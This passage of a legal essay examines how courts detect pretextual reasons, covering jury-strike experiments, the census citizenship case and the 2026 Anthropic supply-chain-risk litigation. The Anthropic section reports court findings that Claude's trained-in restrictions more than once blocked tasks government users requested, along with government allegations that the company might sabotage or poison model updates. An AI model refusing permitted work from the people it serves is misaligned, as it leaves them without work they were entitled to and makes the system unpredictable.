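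One reply is that courts should not punish people for motives they were unaware of. Krieger's two levels of remedy partly answer this, because a worker can recover lost pay without anyone treating the employer as a wrongdoer. Wax, in *Discrimination as Accident* (1999), made a more practical objection. She accepted that unconscious bias can be a form of unequal treatment and can harm people, but she compared it to a workplace accident. Making employers pay for accidents is useful when it leads them to take precautions, but she thought they had no reliable way to prevent unconscious bias. She expected them instead to reduce their legal risk in ways they could control, such as not dismissing employees who might sue.

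Wax also thought that damages would often go to the wrong people. If unconscious bias only sometimes affects decisions, courts will compensate workers it never affected and turn away others who lost their jobs because of it. She considered paying every possible victim a fraction of the damages but rejected that too, because the payments would still have little to do with who had been harmed.

### Experiments on the reasons people give

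Psychologists, unlike courts, can present the same decision to many people and change only the race or sex of the person concerned. Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, asked college students, law students and practicing lawyers to play a prosecutor with one peremptory strike left. The defendant was a Black man accused of robbery and assault, and the case relied heavily on DNA evidence. Participants had to strike either a journalist who had written about police misconduct or an advertising executive who distrusted statistics. Some read that the journalist was Black and the executive white, and the others read the reverse.

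Morrison's *Negotiating peremptory challenges* reports that participants struck the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% when he was white. Everyone had to strike one of the two men, so they struck the executive 47% of the time when he was Black and 23% when he was white. Yet 96% of participants gave either the journalist's familiarity with police misconduct or the executive's distrust of statistics as their most important reason.

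A judge who heard only one of these explanations could not tell whether race had changed the choice. Of 100 people who consider the Black journalist, 77 strike him. The other group's results suggest that 53 would also have struck a white journalist, so race made the difference for 24, assuming it stopped nobody from striking him. The chance that race was a but-for cause of any one strike is therefore 24 in 77, or about 31%. For strikes of the Black executive, it is 24 in 47, or 51%. A judge who used the ordinary standard of proof and allowed every strike of the journalist would be right more often than wrong, but would still allow 24 strikes that depended on race. These figures support Wax's point about compensation, because even when a bias is large and well measured, we may not be able to tell which individuals it affected.

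The experiment does not show that the participants deceived themselves. Some may have known that race influenced them and preferred not to admit it. Real lawyers have an even stronger reason to hide it, because they would lose the strike if they admitted it. Morrison quotes a trial lawyer who said that "pretext is the name of the game here". A judge faces much the same problem either way, because sincere and insincere prosecutors offer the same plausible reasons.

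Two other experiments examined how people arrive at such reasons. Norton, Vandello and Darley, in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004), asked participants to choose a manager for a construction company from two candidates, one with more education and the other with more experience. When the candidates' sex was hidden, 76% chose the better-educated one. When that candidate was a man, 75% chose him, but when she was a woman, only 43% did. The participants' stated standards also changed. About half ranked education above experience when the man had more education or when the candidates' sex was hidden, but only 22% did when the woman had more education.

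In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to choose a police chief. One finalist was streetwise and the other was well educated, and the researchers varied which of them was a man. Participants decided that the job required whatever strengths the man had, though they did not rate the woman as less educated or less streetwise than a man with the same file. When other participants had to commit to criteria before learning the candidates' sex, the discrimination disappeared. This result weakens Wax's claim that employers have no way of preventing unconscious bias, at least for decisions where they can set the criteria in advance.

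The direction of the bias is less stable than these results suggest. In *Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Race-Based Peremptory Challenges*, Kennard (2011) adapted the jury experiment for 171 working prosecutors, who had on average seven years' experience and had questioned about 40 jury panels. The defendant was a Black high school basketball player accused of beating a white teammate. Race again affected whom the prosecutors struck, but this time the bias was against the white candidate. *On the Trajectory of Discrimination* (Schaerer et al., 2023) combined decades of field experiments that used fictitious job applications. It found that employers' bias against women in male-dominated jobs had declined and was no longer detectable in the most recent years, so a 2004 result about a construction manager may not hold today. The tendency to explain a biased choice in neutral terms may be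 more stable, since none of Kennard's prosecutors gave race as a reason for a strike. Her evidence for this is limited because she had asked them to imagine defending the strike against a *Batson* objection.

Studies also have mixed results on whether reminding people of the law helps. In Kennard's study, race was less likely to affect prosecutors' decisions when she warned them about *Batson*. But she describes a 2007 study by Norton, Sommers and Brauner in which college students struck women more often than men from the jury of a woman accused of killing her abusive husband. Telling the students that the law forbade strikes based on sex did not reduce the bias, and it made them better at giving other reasons.

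In real trials, the duty to explain has had modest effects at best. The Jury Expert's *On the Obstacles to Jury Diversity* (2009) summarizes a study of 317 capital trials in Philadelphia between 1981 and 1997, which found that *Batson* had "no effect whatever" on how prosecutors struck Black jurors. Kennard cites another study, of 184 federal appeals, in which lawyers gave race-neutral explanations in more than three-quarters of the cases and the courts accepted 79% of those explanations, some of which may have been true.

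All these experiments are about individuals, mostly making one quick decision with nothing at stake. An organization might be better at catching rationalizations, since a colleague may ask why experience now matters more than education, and an old job description may show that it did not matter last year. But an organization can also make rationalizations harder to detect. A manager tells the personnel office that he needs someone streetwise, the office puts this in the advertisement, and a spokesman who never met the candidates sincerely repeats it. The experiments also varied race and sex, not money or ambition, so they don't measure how often companies rationalize profitable decisions. They do show that someone can give a plausible reason, and perhaps believe it, when a different fact changed the choice, so a speaker's evident sincerity is weak evidence that the stated reason affected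 the decision.

### Rules that set sincerity aside

Some states no longer ask judges to decide whether a lawyer who strikes a juror is sincere. Under General Rule 37, which the Washington Supreme Court adopted in 2018, a judge must refuse a peremptory strike if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. The judge need not find that the lawyer meant to discriminate. The rule defines the observer as someone who knows that unconscious bias, as well as deliberate discrimination, has unfairly kept people off juries in Washington.

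The rule also lists reasons that judges must presume invalid because lawyers have long used them to exclude minorities. These reasons include distrusting the police, living in a high-crime neighborhood and having a close relationship with someone who has been arrested. A lawyer who wants to rely on a juror's demeanor, such as a failure to make eye contact, has to alert the judge and the other side so they can check it.

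California passed a similar law, Assembly Bill 3070, in 2020, and judges have applied it to criminal trials since 2022. They must refuse a strike if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would view race, sex or another protected trait as a factor, which the law defines as more than a mere possibility but less than more likely than not. Its longer list of suspect reasons includes personal appearance, so the prosecutor in *Purkett* who objected to a man's long hair would need clear and convincing evidence to justify the strike under this law. Judges may consider only the reasons the lawyer gave, whereas the trial judge in *Hicks* could find a motive the employer had never mentioned.

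The unequal harm from the two kinds of error helps explain the low threshold. Wrongly refusing a strike deprives a lawyer of one choice of juror, while wrongly allowing one excludes a citizen because of race and may make the trial less fair. If the second error is four times as bad as the first, the judge should refuse a strike once the chance that race made the difference exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The strikes of the Black journalist, where that chance is 31%, would then fail, although they pass the ordinary standard of proof.

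As a result, honest lawyers sometimes lose a strike they wanted for a legitimate reason. A fixed list can also miss much of the bias. The journalist's articles about the police come close to a listed reason, but the executive's distrust of statistics is on neither state's list, and race affected strikes of the executive just as much.

Appeals courts have enforced the new rules. In *State v. Tesfasilasye* (2022), the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because an objective observer could view race as a factor in the prosecutor's strikes of two people of color. Such decisions show that judges now reject explanations they would probably have accepted under *Batson*. To find out whether juries have become more diverse, researchers would have to compare strikes before and after the rules changed, and separate the effect of the rules from other changes in who reports for jury duty.

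Arizona went further and abolished peremptory strikes from 2022. The American Society of Trial Consultants' *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* opposes abolition and argues there are better ways to deal with bias. The society's members advise lawyers on choosing juries, so they have an interest in keeping the strikes.

An objective-observer rule is easier to justify for jury selection than for a discrimination suit. Refusing a strike takes a few minutes, costs no money and does not require the judge to accuse a lawyer of lying. If Ruth could collect damages whenever an observer could view her sex as a factor, her employer might have to pay for a decision that her sex had not affected.

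### An unbiased boss and a biased report

So far the manager who fired Ruth has also been the person with the bias, but in a larger company they may be different people. Suppose a shift supervisor resents working with women and reports every one of Ruth's late arrivals but ignores the men's. A personnel director in another city reads the file and fires her. The director has never met Ruth and honestly believes she is the worst timekeeper on the shift.

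The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub, a hospital technician, was also an Army reservist, and his training took him away one weekend a month and several weeks a year. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, and her boss, Michael Korenchuk, resented this. Korenchuk called Staub's military duties "a bunch of smoking and joking". In January 2004 Mulally gave Staub a written warning for breaking a rule about staying in his work area, but Staub says there was no such rule. In April Korenchuk reported that Staub had violated the warning by leaving his desk without telling a supervisor. Staub says he had left a voicemail. Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, reviewed Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub protested that Mulally had invented the first accusation out of hostility to the military, but Buck did not ask Mulally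 about this.

A jury awarded Staub $57,640 under a federal statute that forbids employers to fire people because of military service. The Seventh Circuit overturned the verdict because nobody had shown that Buck was hostile to the military, and she had looked into the case herself instead of relying entirely on Staub's supervisors. Lawyers call Staub's argument the "cat's paw" theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull roasting chestnuts out of a fire and then eats them. Posner brought the phrase into employment law in 1990.

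The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Staub. Scalia wrote that an employer is liable if a supervisor, acting out of hostility to the military, does something intended to get an employee fired, and that act is a proximate cause of the dismissal (one close enough to the result for the law to count it). An unbiased person's review does not automatically protect the employer, because the reviewer may rely on the supervisor's biased report. The employer is not liable if the review leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to what the supervisor did. For example, if the personnel director had checked everyone's time-clock records and fired Ruth under a rule applied equally to the men, the supervisor's selective reports would no longer matter.

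Scalia required one person to have both the hostile motive and the intention to bring about the dismissal. He would not combine the supervisor's hostility with Buck's decision and attribute both to the hospital. His rule therefore covers a supervisor who schemes, but it is unclear whether it covers one who sincerely thinks Ruth unreliable because he notices only her late arrivals. Krieger's objection applies to the sincere supervisor as much as to the manager.

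The case also shows the risk of asking only the person who signed the letter. Buck could have sworn truthfully that she fired Staub for leaving his desk, and her own emails might have supported her. Finding the operative reason would have required asking who told her he had left it, and why they told her.

### Boards whose members have different reasons

A board has no single decision-maker to question. Suppose the five directors of Ruth's company vote 3–2 to close her warehouse. One of the three thinks it is losing money, another thinks the building is unsafe, and the third wants to get rid of a workforce that is mostly women. The company announces that it is closing the warehouse because of losses, but that was only one director's reason. All three votes were necessary, so each director's reason, including the illegal one, was a but-for cause of the closure.

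If all five directors had voted to close it, no single vote would have been necessary, so the third director's prejudice would not have been a but-for cause, even though the director was just as prejudiced and voted the same way. Counting votes also ignores influence. A director who wrote the financial forecast that persuaded the others may have affected the outcome far more than a single vote would, and if the forecast was slanted, the board relied on that director much as Buck relied on Korenchuk.

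Judges have struggled to decide whose motives count in suits against local governments. Janet Scott-Harris was the head and only employee of a city department in Fall River, Massachusetts. She prepared to fire a temporary worker for making racist remarks, but the worker had political connections and complained to city officials. The city council later voted 6–2 to abolish the department, officially to save money. A jury found that Scott-Harris's speech had been a motivating factor and held the city liable. In *Scott-Harris v. City of Fall River* (1997), the First Circuit set aside the verdict against the city because she had evidence of bad motives for only two council members, too few to attribute their motives to the council. The judges left open whether strong evidence about a large bloc, together with signs that other members were complicit, might be enough without proof about a majority.

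Requiring proof of a majority's motives protects a council from liability for one member's prejudice, but it also makes a motive easier to hide, since members need only keep quiet about it. Judges can partly avoid this problem by studying what the group did, as they do under *Arlington Heights*. Minutes, drafts and the papers members received before voting can show which reasons they discussed and when each one first appeared. If the directors of Ruth's company had seen no figures on the warehouse's losses before they voted, losses could hardly have been the board's reason, whatever each director privately believed.

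## The census citizenship-question case and later rulings on government pretext

A private employer in the United States can usually fire someone without giving a reason, but federal agencies must explain their decisions. Judges base this requirement on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires them to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". A false explanation can therefore undo an agency's decision even if nobody proves that the hidden motive was illegal. Ruth's employer, by contrast, can lie about why it fired her and still win if the real reason was nepotism.

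The leading example is the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Five justices did not believe the reason Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave for deciding to ask every household about citizenship in the 2020 census.

### The presumption of regularity

Judges start by assuming that public officials acted properly and for the reasons they gave, an assumption lawyers call the presumption of regularity. Thomas, who dissented in the census case, traced it to a 1926 decision. He gave the usual justification, that judges should hesitate before accusing executive officials of bad faith because those officials swear to support the Constitution, as judges do, and it makes them responsible for carrying out the laws.

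The presumption can be pictured as a lower starting probability. In an earlier example, four independent signs raised the estimated probability of pretext from 20% to 80%. An observer who starts at 5% and finds the same four signs reaches only 46%.

Judges also ordinarily consider only the explanation the agency gave at the time and the "administrative record", the agency's own compilation of the materials it considered. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of a trial judge's decision to let lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had set fees at a Kansas City livestock market. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a highway through a Memphis park, recognized an exception. If challengers make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", a judge may inquire into what officials were thinking and order discovery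 beyond the record.

Under this rule, challengers need evidence of bad faith to get discovery, but most of that evidence is in files they can see only through discovery. A fired worker whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss gets discovery without first having to show bad faith.

### How the Commerce Department got its request

Until 1950, the census usually asked all households about citizenship or place of birth. It later asked only a sample, and since 2010 the question has appeared on a separate survey that goes to about 2.6% of households a year. The Census Bureau opposed asking every household again because it expected some noncitizens not to respond. The count determines how many House seats and how much federal money each state receives. The Bureau predicted that the question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%, and later raised the estimate to 5.8%.

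Ross announced his decision in a March 2018 memo. He wrote that he was acting on a request from the Justice Department, which wanted better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. That law forbids drawing districts that dilute minority votes. To decide whether a minority group could form a majority in a district, judges look at how many of its members are citizens of voting age. The Justice Department said that the survey it used for citizenship data had wide margins of error and gave no figures for individual census blocks, the small areas from which officials build districts.

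Internal documents later showed that Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office in early 2017. Nothing in them suggested that he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy did not know why he wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request for citizenship data from the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts, then from the Department of Homeland Security. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and both attempts failed. He then asked his staff whether Ross could add the question without a request.

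Commerce staff also suggested the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which does enforce the act. The division showed no interest until Ross personally contacted Attorney General Jeff Sessions. The Justice Department sent its request in December 2017, in a letter that drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff and advisers. It specifically requested a citizenship question on the census, not just better data, and declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of supplying the data.

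### The 12,000 pages

Eighteen states sued, along with several cities and immigrant groups. In June 2018 the government gave the trial judge, Jesse Furman, an administrative record that included the Justice Department's letter. On its own, that record fitted Ross's account that his department was answering the Justice Department's request. Soon afterwards, at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added a short memo giving "further background". In it he disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked the Justice Department whether it would make the request.

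The challengers argued that if Ross had worked on the question for months before the letter arrived, the record must be missing documents from those months. Furman agreed and ordered the government to complete it. The two sides then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of emails and other internal papers, which contained most of the evidence about the search for an agency to request the question. Furman also ordered several officials to testify, though the Supreme Court blocked the challengers' lawyers from questioning Ross.

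Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, thought Furman had ordered testimony too early, because the evidence at that point justified only completing the record. But he held that the 12,000 pages largely justified the testimony in retrospect. Thomas objected that Roberts was using later evidence to excuse a mistake, and that he never said which documents made the strong showing of bad faith. Thomas was right that Roberts should have been more specific. But the mistake mattered less than Thomas suggested, because the documents came from the order to complete the record, which the government had not challenged, and Furman later held that they were enough to prove pretext without any testimony.

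### Reasonable but contrived

Roberts began his discussion of pretext with four propositions that he regarded as settled:

1. An agency must disclose the basis of its decision so that judges can review it.
2. Judges ordinarily evaluate only the explanation the agency gave at the time, in light of the existing record.
3. Judges may not reject a stated reason simply because the agency might also have had unstated ones, and may not set aside a policy solely because politics might have influenced it.
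4. Judges may inquire into officials' thinking after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior.

Roberts had already concluded that Ross's choice was reasonable on the evidence. The Bureau wanted to rely on citizenship records from other agencies, which would have left it to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people. Ross's plan would have combined those records with a census question and reduced that number to 13.8 million, but it would also have brought in wrong answers from respondents. The Bureau could not say how the errors in the two methods compared. It also could not prove that the citizenship question was the reason noncitizens had been less likely to return earlier forms, which had also asked dozens of other questions. Roberts thought that choosing between two uncertain methods was Ross's job, and Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh agreed. Breyer and the other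 three liberal justices thought Ross had ignored strong evidence that the question would make both the count and the citizenship data worse.

The liberal justices joined Roberts on pretext and the conservatives dissented, so he was the only justice in both majorities. His two conclusions are compatible because an official could sensibly have added the question to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, even though the evidence suggested that Ross had not added it for that purpose.

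Roberts saw nothing improper in a new secretary arriving with a policy in mind, looking for support in other agencies and asking lawyers for a legal basis. He was troubled that Ross had presented the decision as an answer to a routine request, although his department had gone to great lengths to obtain that request. The Voting Rights Act was the only reason Ross gave. If he had given a second reason that had influenced him, the decision might have survived under the third proposition. Because his sole reason "seems to have been contrived", the Court had no genuine explanation to review. Roberts wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free", and that agencies must give real reasons, which judges and "the interested public" can examine.

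Roberts did not say what Ross's real reason was. Furman had described it as unknown but unrelated to the Voting Rights Act, and had found that the challengers had not proved a discriminatory motive. Melvin Hicks lost his employment suit on much the same findings, but the census challengers won because giving a false explanation was itself the violation in their case.

The challengers' victory was also limited because Roberts did not rule that a citizenship question was unlawful. He sent the matter back to the Commerce Department, which could try again with a better explanation.

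### Objections from Thomas and Alito

Thomas, joined by Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, wrote that the Court had never invalidated an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He was willing to assume that judges could do so if the stated reason had played no part in the decision. In his view, the evidence showed at most that Ross also had other reasons.

He offered innocent explanations for much of it. The director's approaches to immigration officials suggested he thought citizenship data would help with immigration policy, not that Ross thought it useless for voting rights. Five other Justice Department lawyers had reviewed the letter. The department had no reason to meet Census Bureau staff who wanted to talk it out of its request. And Ross had adjusted his plan after hearing the Bureau's views, which one would not expect if the process were for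 show. Thomas thought a judge who already distrusted the administration could pin such facts to a corkboard and connect them with string to make "an eye-catching conspiracy web". If the evidence supported an honest and a dishonest account equally well, the presumption of regularity required judges to accept the honest one.

Some of these explanations are convincing, especially the one about the meeting. But they don't explain why Ross wanted the question for months before anyone linked it to voting rights. He may have needed the letter to go ahead, since he had to defend the decision publicly, but that doesn't mean he added the question because of what the letter said. Breyer also pointed out that the official who wrote the letter had admitted in testimony that the question was not necessary for enforcing the act. The two accounts were therefore not equally plausible, and a tie-breaking presumption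 would not have helped Ross.

Thomas also worried about future cases, because almost every major policy has opponents who can accuse officials of hiding their motives, and even an unsuccessful suit can tie officials up in depositions. His example was the Federal Communications Commission's 2015 rules for internet providers, which he thought the majority's approach would have put at risk. A dissenting commissioner had said the agency changed its position only because President Obama told it to. The example shows how easily opponents can make the accusation, but the comparison is imperfect. Commissioners who respond to a president's wishes may also believe the reasons they publish, and the third proposition protects them if they do.

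Alito went further, arguing that the law left the content of the census entirely to the Secretary, so judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons". He warned that any of about 1,000 federal trial judges might now order Cabinet officers to answer questions about their motives.

The law professor Benjamin Eidelson defended the ruling in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021) as a way of protecting political accountability. Voters and members of Congress can respond to a decision only if they know which reasons to argue about, and an official who gives a false reason avoids that argument. A judge who rejects the false reason still leaves the policy choice to the official, but makes the official defend it openly. This answers Alito's complaint that judges were meddling in census policy. Eidelson's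 defense fits less well with the third proposition, which lets an agency publish a genuine but bland reason and keep quiet about a controversial one that mattered more.

### After the remand

The government had little time to offer another explanation, because it had told the courts that it had to start printing the forms by the end of June 2019. On July 2 its lawyers said the forms would not include the question. The next day President Trump wrote on Twitter that the administration was still pursuing it, and on July 5 he told reporters that it was needed for drawing congressional districts. The Justice Department then tried to replace its whole legal team, but Furman refused to let most of the lawyers withdraw without giving reasons.

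On July 11 Trump dropped the question and ordered federal agencies to give the Commerce Department the citizenship records they already had. That was close to what the Census Bureau had recommended. The 2020 census did not ask about citizenship.

In 2022, three years after the Supreme Court's ruling, a House committee released drafts of a 2017 memo in which a Commerce Department lawyer discussed using citizenship data to divide House seats among the states. The drafts support the finding that voting rights did not prompt the plan to add the citizenship question, although a lawyer's memo cannot prove what Ross himself wanted.

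### Two claims of pretext that failed

Alito feared that judges would treat the census case as a model, but the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Biden v. Texas* (2022). The Department of Homeland Security had ended a program that made some asylum seekers wait in Mexico for their hearings, but a trial judge found its explanation inadequate. The department reconsidered and ended the program again, with a fuller explanation. Texas and Missouri argued that the department had never seriously considered any other outcome. Roberts, again writing for the Court, answered that an agency may prefer a result in advance. He described the census case as an "accumulation of unusual circumstances" and found nothing comparable in the department's second decision.

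The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, rejected a similar accusation in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). Trump had cited national security in an executive order that ended collective bargaining at many agencies. Unions said he was punishing them for opposing him, and pointed to hostile remarks in talking points that accompanied the order. The judges held that the order itself contained no retaliatory language, that it had a legitimate basis in national security, and that Trump would have issued it even without hostility toward the unions.

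### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A few months later Rita Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco, decided that another national security explanation from the government was a pretext. The case was *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), brought by the company that makes the Claude AI models.

Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's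 CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He relied on section 3252, a statute that lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them.

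Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the security reason in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the department would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. Lin found this explanation implausible and probably pretextual. Her evidence included many of the signs of pretext that judges look for in employment cases.

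The memo came after the decision it was meant to justify. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael's memo is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. Lin contrasted those few days with *Biden v. Texas*, where the agency took six weeks. The department also had not recorded any such concern about Anthropic before the dispute. It had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, while the two restrictions were in force.

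The government's account of the danger also changed. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new version first. A week after his first declaration, Michael wrote only about the risk from future updates. The government's lawyers later said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" an update.

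Hegseth had skipped required steps too. Department rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who ran research and engineering. The statute requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth stated that none was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered the alternatives.

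Finally, officials did not behave as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply the same product days before he called it a danger. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The White House later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Michael's email was not in the administrative record, but Lin admitted it because the record already contained significant evidence of pretext. She said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

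The government had argued that Anthropic might tamper with its model whatever the contract allowed, and a new contract would not have reduced that risk. The email has an innocent reading if the department was instead worried that Anthropic's terms might restrict its operations, because a contract with better terms would have made that less likely.

### What the pretext was hiding

Lin went further than the Supreme Court had in the census case and identified the real motive. She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, which violated the First Amendment. In his announcement, Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial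 reason for the government's actions, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without criticizing it publicly, and that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating. Lin thought they might well have been willing to make a deal quietly after punishing the company in public.

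The evidence against the sabotage explanation is stronger than the evidence that speech was the real motive. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it depend on whether Anthropic accepted the contract terms. That suggests he may have been punishing the refusal itself, or using the designation as leverage. But the dispute had been in the press since January, and Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk before then. The uncertainty about motive matters much more for the free speech claim than under the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes a contrived reason unlawful whatever the real motive was.

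Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims and held that the company was entitled to have the designation set aside and its enforcement permanently blocked. She still allowed the department to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, but both sides had asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until judges in Washington ruled on a related case.

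### The opposite result in Washington

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the challenge, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

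The difference comes partly from the statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may "subvert" a system. Under the 2018 act, the government does not have to portray the supplier as an enemy, because the act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, found ample support for the department's conclusion that Claude presented such a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work as intended.

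The judges also interpreted some of the same events differently. Lin had noted that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved Claude's ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix them. She also found that Amodei had assured the department, before the designation, that the company did not object to the military operation. A judge who treats these incidents as a real warning will see less of a mismatch between the government's reason and its decision. Katsas rejected the free speech claim because he found that the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on its support for AI regulation.

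Ample support for a reason does not prove that officials acted on it. Roberts found the census decision reasonable even though he rejected the stated reason for it. But unpredictable refusals are a more believable worry than sabotage, and they are connected to the contract dispute that led to the exclusion. If Hegseth was worried about such refusals, the exclusion under the 2018 act had a genuine reason, even though the sabotage story did not hold up.

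National security makes it harder to settle how closely judges should examine such a reason. Shortly before both rulings, Tuli (2026) argued in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts have to distinguish genuine security judgments from pretextual ones. At the D.C. Circuit argument in May, Katsas and Judge Rao had asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They also suggested that distrust of the vendor might be reason enough. Lin thought that accepting this would let the government punish any supplier it found difficult. Judges have good grounds for deferring to the military about how a weapon system might fail, but less reason to defer about whether an official's emails match his memo, because judging that takes no military expertise.

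Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The D.C. Circuit's decision will not bind the Ninth Circuit, which would hear any appeal from Lin's ruling.

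## What agencies must explain when they reverse a policy

In the census and Anthropic cases, the challengers had emails and other evidence from inside the government. Most people who challenge an agency's change of policy have only its published explanation and the official record. Judges have rules for deciding whether that explanation is good enough, and they can usually apply them without asking whether the officials were sincere.

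### The reasons given at the time

The basic rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, asked the commission to approve a reorganization. While its plans were pending, its managers bought 12,407 of its roughly 159,000 preferred shares, which would have helped give them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The commission found that they had bought honestly and at a fair price. It still made them surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, because it believed courts had long forbidden managers to trade in such circumstances.

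Frankfurter, writing for the majority, found that courts had not done this. The commission's lawyers also argued that a strict rule made sense because the commission had studied many reorganizations and knew how much power managers have over their timing and course. Frankfurter agreed that the commission could set stricter standards than the courts had. But it had not claimed to be doing that when it issued the order, and judges must evaluate an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on.

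Courts may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave, but they do not apply this rule to trial judges or Congress. An appeals court can uphold a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason, and Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated. In *SEC v. Chenery*, Justice Frankfurter compared agencies to juries. Appeals judges cannot find a fact that only a jury may find. Congress had likewise given the policy choice to the commission, and judges who upheld its order on a new ground would be making that choice themselves. The rule was therefore about who had the authority to decide, but it also bars post hoc justification, since an agency cannot wait until someone sues and then pick whichever reason works best in court.

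### The airbags nobody mentioned

Forty years later, in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court applied the rule to an agency that had dropped a safety requirement. In 1977 the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", devices that protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. Carmakers could use either airbags or seatbelts that fastened automatically. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's car safety agency, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

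In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA rescinded the order before it took effect. The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA no longer expected enough benefit to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

White, writing for the Court, answered that this showed at most that detachable belts were a bad way to comply. NHTSA could have kept the requirement and insisted on airbags, which it still considered effective, but "not one sentence" of its explanation discussed that option. Agencies don't have to consider every conceivable alternative, but this one was already in the rule NHTSA was abandoning. White refused to consider the reasons that lawyers defending the rescission offered for not requiring airbags, such as problems with small cars and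 a hostile public, because the agency had not given those reasons itself.

He also listed the usual grounds for calling a decision arbitrary. An agency may have relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or ignored an important aspect of the problem. Its explanation may also contradict the evidence, or be too implausible to reflect a difference of opinion or the agency's expertise.

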